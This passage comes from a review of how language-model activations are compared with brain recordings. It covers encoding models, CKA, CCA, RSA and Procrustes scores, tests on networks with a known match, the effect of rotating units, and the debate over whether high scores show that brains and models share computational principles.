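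For voxels that respond most to sentences that are hard to process, adding the language model's activations to surprisal did not significantly improve prediction. For voxels that distinguish concrete from abstract sentences, the activations improved prediction substantially, and they also did better than a control in which the activations did not match the sentences. But two of the features that often helped to predict voxels tracked the number of tokens, so sentence length was still a confound. The comparison with surprisal also does not show whether the rest of the gain came from the meanings of individual words or from context.

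Surprisal does not always explain brain scores. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, surprisal did not reproduce how scores rise and fall across a model's layers.

*Large language models reveal the neural tracking of linguistic context* (Puffay, Mischler and colleagues, 2026) directly measures what context adds. Three epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes heard two conversations at once and followed one of them. There were 25 trials of about 44 seconds, and the regression always predicted a trial it had not been trained on. The input layer of the language model, Mistral-7B, gives a word the same numbers in every context, and each later layer mixes in more of the preceding text, so a later layer's gain over the input layer shows how much context helps.

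For the conversation that the patients followed, the median gain in correlation over the input layer at the sixth layer was 0.023 in one patient and 0.028 in another. At the eighth layer, it ranged from 0.012 to 0.044 across the three patients. When Puffay and colleagues replaced the words before each target word with the same number of words from an unrelated story, the later layers no longer improved on the input layer. Since each word kept its position in the text, position cannot explain the original gain. Mistral-7B's activations also predicted activity beyond what the loudness of the speech could explain.

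These gains are about as large as the one Feghhi and colleagues found in the larger passage experiment, where adding GPT2-xl to length, position and word vectors raised the correlation from roughly 0.17 to 0.19. In the smaller experiment, the rise was about 0.01. The recordings, models and controls all differ, and three patients are too few to say how much the gain varies between people. In one patient, Puffay and colleagues found a gain of 0.015 even for the conversation the patient was told to ignore.

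## Do different scores agree, and do they recognise a known match?

Controls estimate how much of an alignment score simpler features can explain. They can't show whether the right model would score highest if it were among the candidates, because nobody knows which model of the brain is right. So researchers have tested this on artificial networks, where they know the answer because they built both systems.

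### Matching layers across networks

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image-recognition networks with the same design but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and counted the match as correct if both layers were at the same depth. With nine candidate layers, guessing would be right 11% of the time. They ran the same test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, using 75,804 tokens as stimuli. With 12 candidate layers, guessing would be right 8% of the time. They read the transformers' activations at four points within each layer, so the table gives a range for the transformers.

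| Score | Image networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1.4% | 85–95% |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 10.6% | 88–95% |
| SVCCA | 9.9% | 76–90% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% | 87–96% |
| Regression | 45.4% | 37–84% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 74–96% |

CCA did no better than guessing on the image networks. Always picking the same layer would be right 11% of the time, which is close to what CCA achieved. The probable reason is that the layers differ so much in width, from 16,384 units in the first layers to 64 in the last. With 50,000 training images, a layer of 16,384 units has a chance mean squared correlation of about 0.33 with any other layer, so the widest layers tend to look similar to everything.

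The transformers' layers all have the same width, and there are far more tokens than dimensions, so the inflation is small and equal for every layer. In this test, the mean squared canonical correlation was more accurate than linear CKA at three of the four points. The fourth comes just after the network multiplies each dimension by a learned factor. This rescaling doesn't affect CCA, so its accuracy was 87.8% both before and after that step. Linear CKA's accuracy rose from 78.6% to 95.6%, which means the learned factors are similar across networks.

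CKA's advantage over CCA therefore depends on the networks and the data. When a study compares a language model's layers with a brain, the layers are equally wide, as in the transformer test, but there are often only a few hundred stimuli. Kornblith and colleagues' test was also easier than any brain comparison because they could measure every unit of both networks without noise.

### A network in place of the brain

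Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, came closer to the conditions of a brain study. They treated one image-recognition network at a time as the brain and scored six candidates against it. For each target, one candidate had the same architecture and, in all but one case, different starting weights. The candidates included three convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, a transformer, and CORnet-S, a recurrent network, whose connections form loops. They used 3,000 units from each target layer, to imitate a partial recording, and 3,200 images of objects.

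With an encoding model, the right architecture had the highest median score for most target layers, but a wrong architecture scored higher for several layers of three of the targets. In one case, the recurrent model CORnet-S scored best for ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections. An analyst who trusted that score would have concluded that the target was recurrent. For some other layers, the right architecture did not score higher than its rivals by a statistically significant margin.

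CKA was highest for the right architecture with every target, but some others scored nearly as high. The margin was larger when Han and colleagues used all the target's units instead of 3,000. The effect of missing channels described earlier may explain part of this, because recording only some of the target's units lowers every candidate's CKA by roughly the same factor and so shrinks the gaps between candidates. Real electrode studies sample far fewer cells, equivalent to between 1 and 200 units per layer by Han and colleagues' estimate.

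Han and colleagues deliberately left out noise to test how well the scores work in ideal conditions. Noise would make identification harder, because it shrinks the differences between candidates as well as the scores. Suppose two models' predictions correlate at 0.80 and 0.75 with a voxel's true response. If the noise ceiling is 0.32, their correlations with the recording are 0.256 and 0.240. With 384 sentences, and predictions that correlate with each other at 0.9, the difference of 0.016 has a standard error of about 0.02, so the second model would often score higher in a single voxel. Averaging over voxels helps only to the extent that their noise is independent.

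Both scores separated the right architecture from the others less well with images of texture and noise than with photographs or rendered objects, even for early layers. This may be partly because there were only 135 texture images, compared with at least 3,000 of each of the other kinds.

Researchers usually want to identify a type of mechanism, such as attention, and don't expect any candidate model to match the brain exactly. Han and colleagues therefore scored 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers against three targets, leaving out any candidate identical to the target. CKA scores did not differ significantly between the two types of network for 15 target layers, and regression scores did not differ significantly for 10. Some networks of a different type from the target scored higher than some of the same type.

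A correct match also may not produce an unusually high score. In Han and colleagues' data, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted recordings from monkey visual cortex about as well as it predicted a second AlexNet. The position paper *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a case where the most predictive models were inconsistent with key properties of the neural circuit they were meant to explain.

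### When scores disagree

Two scores can rank the same models in opposite orders even with unlimited, noise-free data. Suppose a brain recording contains two independent features, with variances of 9 and 1. Model A contains the higher-variance feature and something unrelated in place of the lower-variance one. Model B contains both features, but with their variances swapped.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
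|---|---|---|
| Share of the recording's variance that a regression explains | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Angular Procrustes score | 0.71 | 0.41 |

The last score, Procrustes analysis, rotates one cloud of data points to lie as close as possible to the other and then measures the remaining mismatch. Model B is the better match by regression and CCA, because a linear map can undo the swap, but model A is better by CKA and Procrustes.

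Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, compared recurrent networks with recordings from two frontal areas of monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of moving dots. Different scores ranked the networks differently. They also gave different answers on whether the networks scored better than baselines made from altered copies of the recordings.

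In studies of human vision, different scores can agree on which models are most similar to the brain but disagree on how similar they are. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with fMRI from ten people watching three-second videos. The same family of video models had the highest overall score by both RSA and an encoding model. By the encoding score, the best models matched or exceeded the similarity between one person's brain and another's in almost every region, but by RSA they did not. The choice of score can therefore determine whether a model appears to match a person's brain as well as another person's brain does. The paper also cites earlier studies, including one by Soni and colleagues (2024), in which different alignment scores ranked models inconsistently.

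For most brain regions, Höfling and colleagues could not distinguish the top model from several very different ones. They counted a model as equivalent if its average score fell within the top model's 95% confidence interval, which they estimated by resampling the ten participants. This criterion is lenient because some participants give clearer signals than others, which widens the interval even if the same model scores higher in every person. Comparing the models within each participant would probably have distinguished more of them.

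Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2024), in *Predictivity and specificity for model-brain alignment methods*, argue that a good method should predict responses accurately and also distinguish the target brain area from other systems. Höfling and colleagues' additional test addresses the second requirement. Each human visual region resembles some other regions more than others, in a pattern that is very similar from person to person. They scored each model layer against every region and checked whether its scores had the same pattern as those of the brain region the layer was supposed to match. Many top-ranked models failed, including some that the ordinary scores did not distinguish from models that did better.

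### Raising a score directly

Cloos and colleagues also tested whether a high score guarantees that two systems contain the same information. They started with a matrix of random numbers, the same size as a recording from a monkey's brain, and adjusted the numbers step by step until one score was close to 1. Along the way, they trained a classifier to read from the matrix what the monkey had been doing, such as whether it was attending to colour or motion.

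For recordings from the frontal eye field, an area that helps control eye movements, a matrix could reach a CKA close to 1 with the recording and still give less accurate classification than the recording did. This also happened with unpenalised regression scored on its own training data, and with cross-validated ridge regression at some penalty strengths.

The threshold for a good score varied with the measure and the dataset. For one recording from the prefrontal cortex, the score at which the matrix held most of the task information ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across measures. An angular Procrustes score of 0.5 was enough for that recording, but the frontal eye field data required 0.8.

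The explanation lies in how each score weights the principal components. If we replace component k of a recording with noise of the same variance, the CKA between the altered and original versions is approximately

1 − λₖ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance of component i. Suppose one component has half the variance and five others have a tenth each. Replacing one of the five lowers CKA only to 0.97, but it lowers the angular Procrustes score to 0.71. Replacing all five, which removes half the variance and five of the six components, still leaves a CKA of 0.83, while the Procrustes score drops to 0.33. If the small components carry the task information, CKA will hardly register its loss.

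Cloos and colleagues replaced the recordings with random Gaussian data that had the same variances, and the optimisation captured the components at nearly the same scores. So the components needed to reach a given score depend mainly on how the variance is spread across them. They also raised pairs of scores together and found that, for the frontal eye field data, a high Procrustes score implies a high CKA score, but not the reverse.

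These matrices were free to take any values, unlike the activations of a language model trained on text. The experiment shows that a high score does not guarantee shared task information, but it does not show that published scores arose this way. In the closest equivalent with language, Rahbar trained models toward fMRI responses, and training on shuffled responses raised CKA almost as much as training on real ones.

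### What the scores imply about decoding

A neuroscientist may care less about the geometry of a system's activations than about what information can be read from them. A decoder is a regression that uses activations to predict a property of the stimulus, such as whether a sentence mentions an animal. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA and CCA can both be derived from decoders.

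Let z be a column of n numbers that labels each sentence, and let the decoder's weights for X be

w = (1/n) G⁻¹ Xᵀz

where the matrix G determines how the decoder penalises its weights. The decoder's output is Xw, and Yv is the output of the corresponding decoder for the brain recording. Harvey and colleagues measure agreement by the dot product of the two outputs. They average it over random labels, and divide by the square root of the product of the averages obtained by comparing each system with itself.

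If G is the identity matrix, the result is exactly linear CKA. The output is XXᵀz/n, so the prediction for each sentence is the sum of all the sentences' labels, weighted by their similarity to that sentence. If G is the covariance matrix of the activations, the output is the ordinary regression fit, and for matrices of equal width the result is the mean squared canonical correlation. When there are more dimensions than sentences, both decoders reproduce any labels exactly and always agree, so CCA gives 1.

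Both scores are averages over random labels, so a sentence about a clarinet and one about an accordion are no more likely to share a label than any other two. We can therefore learn little from either score about a particular property, such as whether a sentence is negated. Model A in the example above has a CKA of 0.99 with the recording, but if its small feature marks negation, a decoder can read negation perfectly from the model and not at all from the recording.

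Harvey and colleagues also derive the labels on which a pair of systems agrees most and least. With CCA's version of the decoder, a canonical correlation of 0.5 means that some labels give outputs that correlate at 0.5 and others at −0.5. They suggest choosing labels to suit the question instead of averaging over random ones. For language, an analyst could use sentence length, topic and grammatical structure as separate labels and report the agreement for each.

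Their results also help explain the one-way relationship that Cloos and colleagues found. After suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the two decoders' outputs are close on average. The converse holds only if the difference between the two similarity tables is concentrated in a few dimensions. When it is spread over many dimensions, each random label picks up little of it, so the decoders can agree well on average even if the Procrustes distance is large.

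This framework assumes that the activations are read out linearly. A low score also doesn't prove that two systems compute differently. Harvey and colleagues cite work by Maheswaranathan and colleagues in which recurrent networks of different designs solved a task in similar ways but had different representational geometries.

### Do the individual units matter?

Rotating a model's activations mixes its dimensions together but does not change CCA, linear CKA, Procrustes or ridge encoding scores, provided the ridge model penalises all weights equally. These scores therefore cannot show whether individual units of a language model correspond to anything in the brain.

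de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested this with 12 language models from six families and the fMRI data from Pereira and colleagues. For each voxel, they found the single model unit whose activations correlated most strongly with it, positively or negatively, over the training passages. The score was the correlation between that unit and that voxel over held-out passages, averaged over voxels, participants and layers. They then rotated the activations at random and repeated the whole procedure. The search covers the same number of units either way, so picking the best one does not favour the original activations.

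The analysis used the 273 voxels per person in the language network whose responses were most repeatable. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 (about 17%) in the larger experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (about 27%) in the smaller one. All 12 models scored lower after rotation in both experiments. Rotation also lowered the match between units and linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical and how pleasant a word's meaning is.

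The original units are still not the best possible set. When de Varda and colleagues used all the language voxels and searched for the rotation that gave the highest score, they got these averages:

| Experiment | Random rotation | Original units | Best rotation found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 |
| Smaller | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 |

The original units score about a third of the way from a random rotation to the best one found. The true optimum is probably higher, because the search had to learn the rotation from a few hundred noisy responses. De Varda and colleagues call the units "partially canonical" because of this intermediate score.

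The study also compared two language models known to match, copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random starts. Their average unit-to-unit correlation over the 627 sentences was 0.30, higher than between Pythia-160M and any other model. The right architecture therefore scored highest, though by a modest margin, as the average over all pairs was 0.27. Rotation lowered the score to 0.25.

In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random start, the gap between original and rotated units was close to zero before training and grew to about 0.014 by the end. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately, may be one cause. In the two largest models, RSA scores rose throughout the same training runs, while the unit-to-unit score peaked early, dropped and only partly recovered.

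Rotation has a small absolute effect on the brain scores. In the larger experiment, the best single unit explains about 0.4% of a voxel's variance before rotation and 0.3% after. But the recordings are very noisy: two readings of the same sentences correlate at only 0.089 in the selected voxels, or 0.131 in the smaller experiment. Even a perfect predictor of responses averaged over three readings could reach a correlation of only about 0.48 in the larger experiment and 0.56 in the smaller one. The real limits are probably lower, because some of the selected voxels looked repeatable by luck. Using the repeatability of all the language voxels gives limits of about 0.29 and 0.39. The loss from rotation is therefore between 2% and 5% of the highest possible score.

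The statistical evidence is narrower than the agreement among 12 models suggests. De Varda and colleagues treated each model as one observation, and their p-value of 0.0005 is the smallest their test can give with 12 models. This supports the claim that other language models would show the effect on these recordings. But all 12 models were compared with the same nine people, five of whom took part in both experiments, so the test provides much weaker evidence about new participants. The result for the smaller experiment was also marginal when only positive correlations counted as matches. De Varda and colleagues attribute this to the late layers of GPT2-xl, where all units move together in one direction.

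The difference is evidence against treating the units as interchangeable with random mixtures of themselves, so it matters for interpreting single units. It doesn't affect claims about what the whole layer can predict, because an encoding model that penalises all weights equally makes the same predictions after any rotation of the layer's activations.

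## Does a high score show that brains and language models share representations?

Whether rotating a layer matters depends on what researchers mean by "shared representations." The phrase can refer to at least five claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What it means | Scores that bear on it | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Model and brain activity vary together across stimuli | Any score compared with a null baseline | A null that keeps the time structure |
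| Linear prediction | Weighted sums of model units predict the recording | Encoding models on held-out data | A noise ceiling and competing simple predictors |
| Similar arrangement | Stimuli that are close together in one system are close together in the other | RSA, CKA, Procrustes | Corrections for few stimuli and channels, and stimuli on which rival models disagree |
| Shared axes | Single model units correspond to single neurons or voxels | Unit-to-unit correlations before and after rotation | Recordings of single neurons |
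| Same computation | Both systems reach their representations by the same steps | None on its own | Interventions and evidence about the intermediate steps |

Dependence is easy to establish. On the reading passages, a list of the number of words in each sentence would be enough.

Linear prediction requires more, but it only tests prediction from model to brain. A model that encoded every property of a text somewhere in its units would predict every brain region that responds to any of those properties, including regions that have little in common. Paris and Finn add that a successful encoding model shows that relevant information is linearly accessible in the activations, but not which components carry it. Controls can also remove the evidence for linear prediction, as they did for all 146 of Jia's final comparisons.

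Saying that a model and a brain arrange stimuli similarly is a stronger claim than saying that one can predict the other. If they arranged the stimuli identically, each would be a rotated and evenly rescaled copy of the other, so each could predict the other perfectly. Perfect prediction does not imply the same arrangement, because a regression can stretch the activations more in some directions than in others. Saying that they share axes is a stronger claim still, since two systems whose units match one to one, at the same scale, must also arrange the stimuli alike. The fMRI evidence for shared axes is modest, and fMRI cannot test the claim for single cells.

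A shared computation and a high alignment score can each occur without the other. Suppose one network stores h in a hidden layer and the next layer computes Wh. A second network stores Ah instead, for some invertible matrix A, and its next layer uses the weights WA⁻¹. The two networks give the same output for every input and differ only in how they represent an intermediate result, yet their CKA can be low. Conversely, one system might count words as they arrive, while another reads the count off the position of the full stop. Both would hold the same number for every sentence, so every alignment score would be perfect even though they computed it differently.

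### Both systems respond to the same text

A language model's activations are a fixed function of the text, so only the text can connect them to the recording of the listener's brain.

The common-cause objection is that any two systems that encode the statistics of language well will be correlated, whether or not they work alike. Suppose a text varies in ten independent and equally important properties, such as topic, sentence length and word frequency. If a brain region and a model each encode five of them, picked at random, the model will predict half of the region's repeatable variance on average. If each encodes eight, they must share at least six, and the model will predict 80% on average. Systems that encode more of the properties overlap more, even when they have nothing else in common. The objection would therefore lead us to expect that models that predict the next word better also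 have higher brain scores, which is what studies have found.

Toneva (2026) reports in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* that language models trained only on written text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech. Longer written words tend to have more speech sounds, so a model that represents the number of letters can predict activity in a region that tracks the number of sounds. When Toneva's team disrupted the information about word length inside a text model, the model could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. Toneva warns that the team recognised the problem only because neuroscientists already understand this region fairly well.

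The text is a common cause of every alignment score, so that alone is not a reason to dismiss a score. The interpretation depends on which property of the text produces the match. It could be word length, which links letters and sounds only by accident, or the meaning of a sentence in context, which is what researchers want to study. Much of the evidence falls between these two cases. Shimizu and colleagues traced most of the match between speech models and the brain to simple features but found a remainder that reflected meaning.

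Other researchers treat this convergence as the finding. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, point out that people understand each other even though no two have the same neuronal tuning. They attribute this to a geometry of internal states that speakers learn from a shared language and a shared world. In their view, language models have learned a similar enough geometry from the same source, despite very different hardware.

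Convergence between language models and brains might teach us more about language than about the brain. Similarly, octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, because both had to form images from light. We can learn a lot from that similarity about what any good eye needs, but much less about how a particular eye is built, since the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells in vertebrates and behind them in octopuses.

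Similarity between brains and language models is informative only if it could have failed to appear. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares models trained on English with models trained on computer code and attributes the brain-like geometry to training on natural language. Code also has nested structure and long-distance dependencies, so the ability to handle such patterns is apparently not enough to produce that geometry. This fits the idea that brains and models both absorbed the statistics of the same language, which supports the common-cause objection and the convergence view equally. The extent of convergence also depends on the score. Gröger and colleagues found that, after calibration, language and vision models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

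Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, looked for a match between models and brains that depends on meaning. They used another of Pereira and colleagues' experiments, in which 17 people saw 180 concepts, such as "bird", in three formats: as a sentence, as a cloud of related words and as a picture. A voxel's consistency score was the average correlation between its responses to the concepts in one format and its responses in another. The 15 models predicted brain activity better where consistency was higher, even in regions that respond only weakly to language. The researchers also found significant similarity with RSA.

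Sentence length cannot explain these results, because the pictures contain no sentences. But the experimenters printed the concept word with every stimulus, including the pictures, so participants read the same word in all three formats. A region that responded to the word's length or frequency could also look consistent across formats. Showing some pictures without the word would test whether the region responds to the concept or to these properties of the word.

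### The argument over shared principles

Nastase and colleagues go beyond convergence. Their argument can be laid out as follows:

- Language models succeed because they encode every kind of linguistic structure as patterns of activity over many units, and because they learn these patterns by predicting words in context.
- The brain also uses patterns over many neurons for vision and movement, and single neurons in language areas respond to mixtures of features.
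- A linear map from a language model's activations predicts brain responses to new words in new contexts, and does so better than phonemes or parts of speech do.
- So the brain and language models have converged on the same format for language, a distributed code in a space with many dimensions.
- So language models work by principles that the brain also uses, and can serve as models of its computations.

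The conclusion about format is probably true, but alignment scores add little support for it. Nastase and colleagues call population codes "nearly ubiquitous" in neuroscience, so language areas very likely use them too. Any neural network that recognises photographs also uses such a code. A good score is also compatible with a more compartmentalised brain. If one group of neurons responded only to grammar and another only to meaning, an encoding model would predict both groups as long as the language model carried both kinds of information, because the regression fits each electrode or voxel separately.

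The comparison with phonemes and parts of speech has a similar weakness. Nastase and colleagues cite a study of about 100 hours of patients' conversations, in which activations from the speech model Whisper predicted brain activity much better than these categories did. Part-of-speech labels were bound to miss much of the response because they treat "clarinet" and "accordion" alike. The result shows that the labels describe brain activity incompletely, but the brain could still represent those categories. Phoneme categories can be partly recovered from Whisper's own activations.

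Recordings of single neurons test the claim about mixed tuning more directly. *大脑如何构建句子？* ("How does the brain build sentences?"; 季, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes a *Nature* study in which researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital recorded 579 neurons in eight epilepsy patients during natural conversation. About 9.2% of the neurons responded specifically to part of speech, and others tracked a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Most neurons were tuned to either sentence structure or word meaning, and very few to both.

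This finding is hard to reconcile with Nastase and colleagues' expectation that the brain encodes syntax and meaning in overlapping groups of neurons with mixed tuning, although they cite other single-neuron studies that did find mixed tuning. The information was still combined across the population as a whole. Brains and language models could therefore still share a format even if their individual units specialize differently.

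The step from a shared format to shared principles is the one that Elliot Murphy (2026), in *No country for old linguists*, disputes. (He is not the Murphy who tested debiased CKA.) His argument is shorter:

- An encoding model can capture features that neural activity represents without the two systems sharing an architecture or algorithm, as Nastase and colleagues accept.
- Different mechanisms can represent the same features.
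- So alignment can constrain hypotheses about the mechanism but cannot, by itself, identify it.

Murphy also argues that Nastase and colleagues slide from alignment to "shared computational principles" and then to language models as mechanistic models of language. Their text partly supports this charge. Before presenting their evidence, they limit themselves to the claim about format and say that encoding alone does not show that the brain uses a similar architecture or algorithm. Their conclusion makes the broader claim that language models succeed because of the same computational principles that govern biological brains. The phrase "fully mechanistic model", which Murphy also criticises, is easier to defend because in context it can simply mean that every step inside a language model can be inspected, whether or not the brain works the same way.

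Murphy's conclusion follows from his premises, but all scientific evidence leaves some alternatives open, so the objection has force only if there are real rival mechanisms that would score equally well. Murphy (2026) tries to supply some in *Formal Properties of Language as Constraints on Neural Dynamics*. The phrase "old men and women" can group as "old men" plus "women" or as "old" plus "men and women". A neural mechanism for grammar has to keep these groupings apart, so it cannot simply add up the activity patterns of the three words, because the sum is the same whichever words are added first. Murphy derives several requirements of this kind and simulates rules for combining patterns. The rules that let an analyst decode the grouping most accurately violated the requirements, so decoding accuracy alone would favour the wrong mechanism.

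That conclusion depends on accepting the requirements, which come from an algebraic theory of syntax. Nastase and colleagues reject the idea that the brain carries out this kind of algebra, so the simulations are unlikely to persuade them. They could also reply that language models are the only systems so far that handle everyday language in full, while Murphy's candidates are small simulations. This is an inference to the best available explanation, and it weakens as more differences between the models and the brain become known. Nastase and colleagues themselves note that language models learn from orders of magnitude more text than a person ever encounters, keep thousands of earlier tokens available word for word, and mostly have no experience beyond text.

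If a system with no built-in grammar can learn to write fluently, then fluent language does not strictly require built-in grammar. Brain recordings cannot strengthen or weaken this argument. The argument also leaves open whether children learn in the same way.

*Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) treats alignment as an intermediate level of evidence that can constrain theories without explaining the mechanism. In the experiment by Puffay and colleagues, for example, replacing the earlier words with words from an unrelated story removed the advantage of the model's later layers. This is evidence against any theory in which the brain's response to a word doesn't depend on what came before it. The brain's mechanism could still resemble a transformer, a network with loops, or a parser that builds grammatical trees.

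Examining the components of a successful encoding model can further narrow the possible explanations for its score. *Tree-like neural codes for syntax in the human brain* reports that a few interpretable components explained most of a neural network's ability to predict recordings from electrodes inside the brain. In the first half second after a word ended, these components encoded the word's form and grammar. Between 0.8 and 1.2 seconds, they encoded the sentence's grammatical tree. So the network may predict the brain partly because it represents the structures that linguists describe. But Nastase and colleagues caution that a network does not necessarily use a structure we can decode from it, and the same is true of the brain.

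### Who did what to whom

Sentences that differ in meaning usually also differ in vocabulary, so a model can match the brain's arrangement of natural sentences just by recognising words. *When word order matters* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2025) used sentences designed to separate meaning from vocabulary. *Human brains track who did what to whom* (Dolan, 2026) reported on the final version in *eLife* in November 2026.

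The 108 sentences form six groups of 18, each built around one event, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Within a group, some sentences add or replace a word, while others keep the words and swap the roles, as in "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment". Of 39 people recruited, 30 remained after exclusions for head movement and poor answers to comprehension questions. Each read every sentence four times in a 7-tesla scanner, which gives a stronger signal than ordinary hospital scanners.

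Fodor and colleagues used RSA to compare the brain's responses with four approaches, controlling for sentence length. Across all 5,778 sentence pairs, every approach correlated positively with the language network. The average of five transformer models did no better than averaging the word vectors (a difference of 0.001). Only 918 pairs (16%) are from the same group. The other 84% compare sentences about different events, which any model can tell apart by vocabulary.

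Within the groups, where vocabulary is nearly the same, the approaches separated:

| Approach | How it represents a sentence | Correlation with the language network |
|---|---|---|
| Word average | The average of its word vectors, ignoring order | −0.204 |
| Transformers | Activation vectors, with results averaged over five models | −0.045 |
| Abstract Meaning Representation | A graph linking the event to its participants | 0.047 |
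| VerbNet-CN | A separate vector for each role, such as who acts and who receives | 0.070 |

The negative values make sense given the design. The two sentences about the cameraman contain the same words, so the word average gives them identical vectors and the highest possible similarity. If the brain's responses to them differ more than its responses to two sentences that differ by an adjective, the model ranks the pairs in the wrong order. The transformers had the same problem to a lesser degree. Fodor and colleagues had predicted how the word average, the transformers and VerbNet-CN would rank before collecting the data.

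They conclude that the results cast doubt on the claim that transformers represent sentence meaning as the brain does. The results are good evidence that transformers and the brain do not arrange these sentences similarly. But the highest correlation is 0.07, and the sentences come from only six events, so it is uncertain how well the result would hold for other sentences. *eLife*'s editors called the evidence solid but noted how tightly controlled the sentences are. Three of the five transformers were built to turn a sentence into a single vector, unlike the GPT models in most encoding studies.

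Fodor and colleagues also asked people online to rate how similar the sentences were in meaning, and within the groups the ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data. This result is harder to interpret. If the brain's similarity table mainly reflected meaning as people judge it, the ratings should have matched it at least as well as VerbNet-CN did. The table may therefore reflect grammatical roles, or something that varies with them, more than overall meaning.

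The study also does not show that language models lack information about roles. VerbNet-CN relied on GPT-4 to label who did what in each sentence, so a language model can work this out. The difference is how much weight roles get in the models' default arrangement of sentences. An encoding model can increase that weight, so the same transformers might still predict the brain's response to a role swap if the information is linearly accessible.

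### Following the steps and changing them

Evidence about computation requires more than comparing finished representations. One approach is to compare the order in which they appear. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, Rapin and colleagues (2025) compared 17 language models with time-resolved brain recordings of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Early layers tended to match early brain responses, and deeper layers matched later ones.

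A shared processing order between brain and model is stronger evidence than a single score, but the task may impose some of that order. Nearly any system that processes words one after another, including a human listener, has to identify a word before combining it with its context. The pattern is also contested, as the title of *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* indicates.

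Researchers can also use a model to change brain activity. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, recorded fMRI responses to 1,000 varied sentences and fitted an encoding model based on GPT activations to predict how strongly the language network responded to each. They then used it to find new sentences predicted to produce unusually strong or weak responses. The sentences had the predicted effects when new participants read them.

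Searching for sentences with extreme predicted brain activity can expose failures that held-out testing on the original sentences cannot. A regression may rely on a link that holds in ordinary text, such as the one between letters and sounds, but that may break down in unusual sentences. The predictions held up under this test. Researchers can also use this method to produce a desired level of brain activity without surgery.

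But controlling brain responses does not require a very accurate model. If predicted and actual responses correlate at 0.4, sentences whose predictions are three standard deviations above average should produce responses 1.2 standard deviations above average, provided the relationship stays linear that far from the average. Searching enough sentences to find such extreme predictions can therefore produce a large effect even when the correlation is moderate.

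Being able to control brain responses also does not identify the mechanism behind them. Tuckute and colleagues predicted a single number per sentence, the overall strength of the brain's response, and found that it depended largely on how surprising and well-formed the sentence was. Any system that estimates surprisal would choose many of the same sentences, whether or not it resembles a brain. The experiment changed the input but not the internal workings of the brain or the model.

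In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) made language models less aligned with the brain and compared them with closely matched models that stayed aligned. The misaligned models did substantially worse on language tasks, so the information that predicts the brain is also useful to the model. The common-cause objection applies here too. If the brain-predictive part of a model contains word meanings, damaging it will harm the model's language skills regardless of how the brain uses those meanings.

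Experiments that train models to match brain recordings have had mixed results. Toneva reports that models tuned on recordings of people listening to stories better predict the brain activity of new people hearing new stories, and that word length does not fully explain the improvement. In Rahbar's study, training on shuffled recordings produced most of the score achieved with real ones. The two findings are compatible because Rahbar scored the models on their training sentences, while Toneva describes tests on new people and stories.

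Researchers could run a more demanding test by disrupting a component of a model, temporarily disrupting the brain region it appears to match, and checking whether the model and the person then make the same kinds of mistakes on the same sentences. Agreement on specific errors would be much harder to explain by the statistics of the text alone.

### Choosing models by their scores

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues object to ranking models by how well they predict neural activity and treating the top-ranked model as the best model of the brain. *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?* argues that neuroscientists never settled what makes a model good, but adopted predictive accuracy as a stand-in and then optimised it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

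The critique also argues that linear regression favours some kinds of features over others, and that this partly determines how models rank. Ridge regression, for example, favours features with high variance. Suppose two models both contain the exact feature a voxel responds to, but the feature is large in one model and small in the other. As in regularised CCA, the penalty shrinks the small feature more. The regression explains 99% of the response if the feature's sum of squares is ten times the penalty, but only 17% if it is a tenth of the penalty. Both models contain the same information about the voxel, so their ranking depends entirely on the size of the feature.

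Several published results address parts of this critique, though none was written as a reply. A bias in the regression matters less when it affects both sides of a comparison about equally. Puffay and colleagues' test with unrelated context used the same layers of the same model, so differences between model architectures cannot explain the result. With their chosen sentences, Tuckute and colleagues showed that a fitted model can make correct predictions well outside the sentences used to fit it, so it does more than rank highly. Thobani and colleagues' proposed specificity requirement would also stop researchers from relying on predictive accuracy alone.

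The two sides also disagree less than the tone of the critique suggests. The critics call for a more pluralistic approach without asking researchers to give up regression. Nastase and colleagues, who defend the value of alignment research, accept that specific claims need theory-motivated comparisons between models and experiments designed to separate competing models. The critique is most damaging to studies that rank many models differing in size, training data and architecture all at once. When Han and colleagues ran such a ranking with the correct architecture among the candidates, regression sometimes put the wrong one first.
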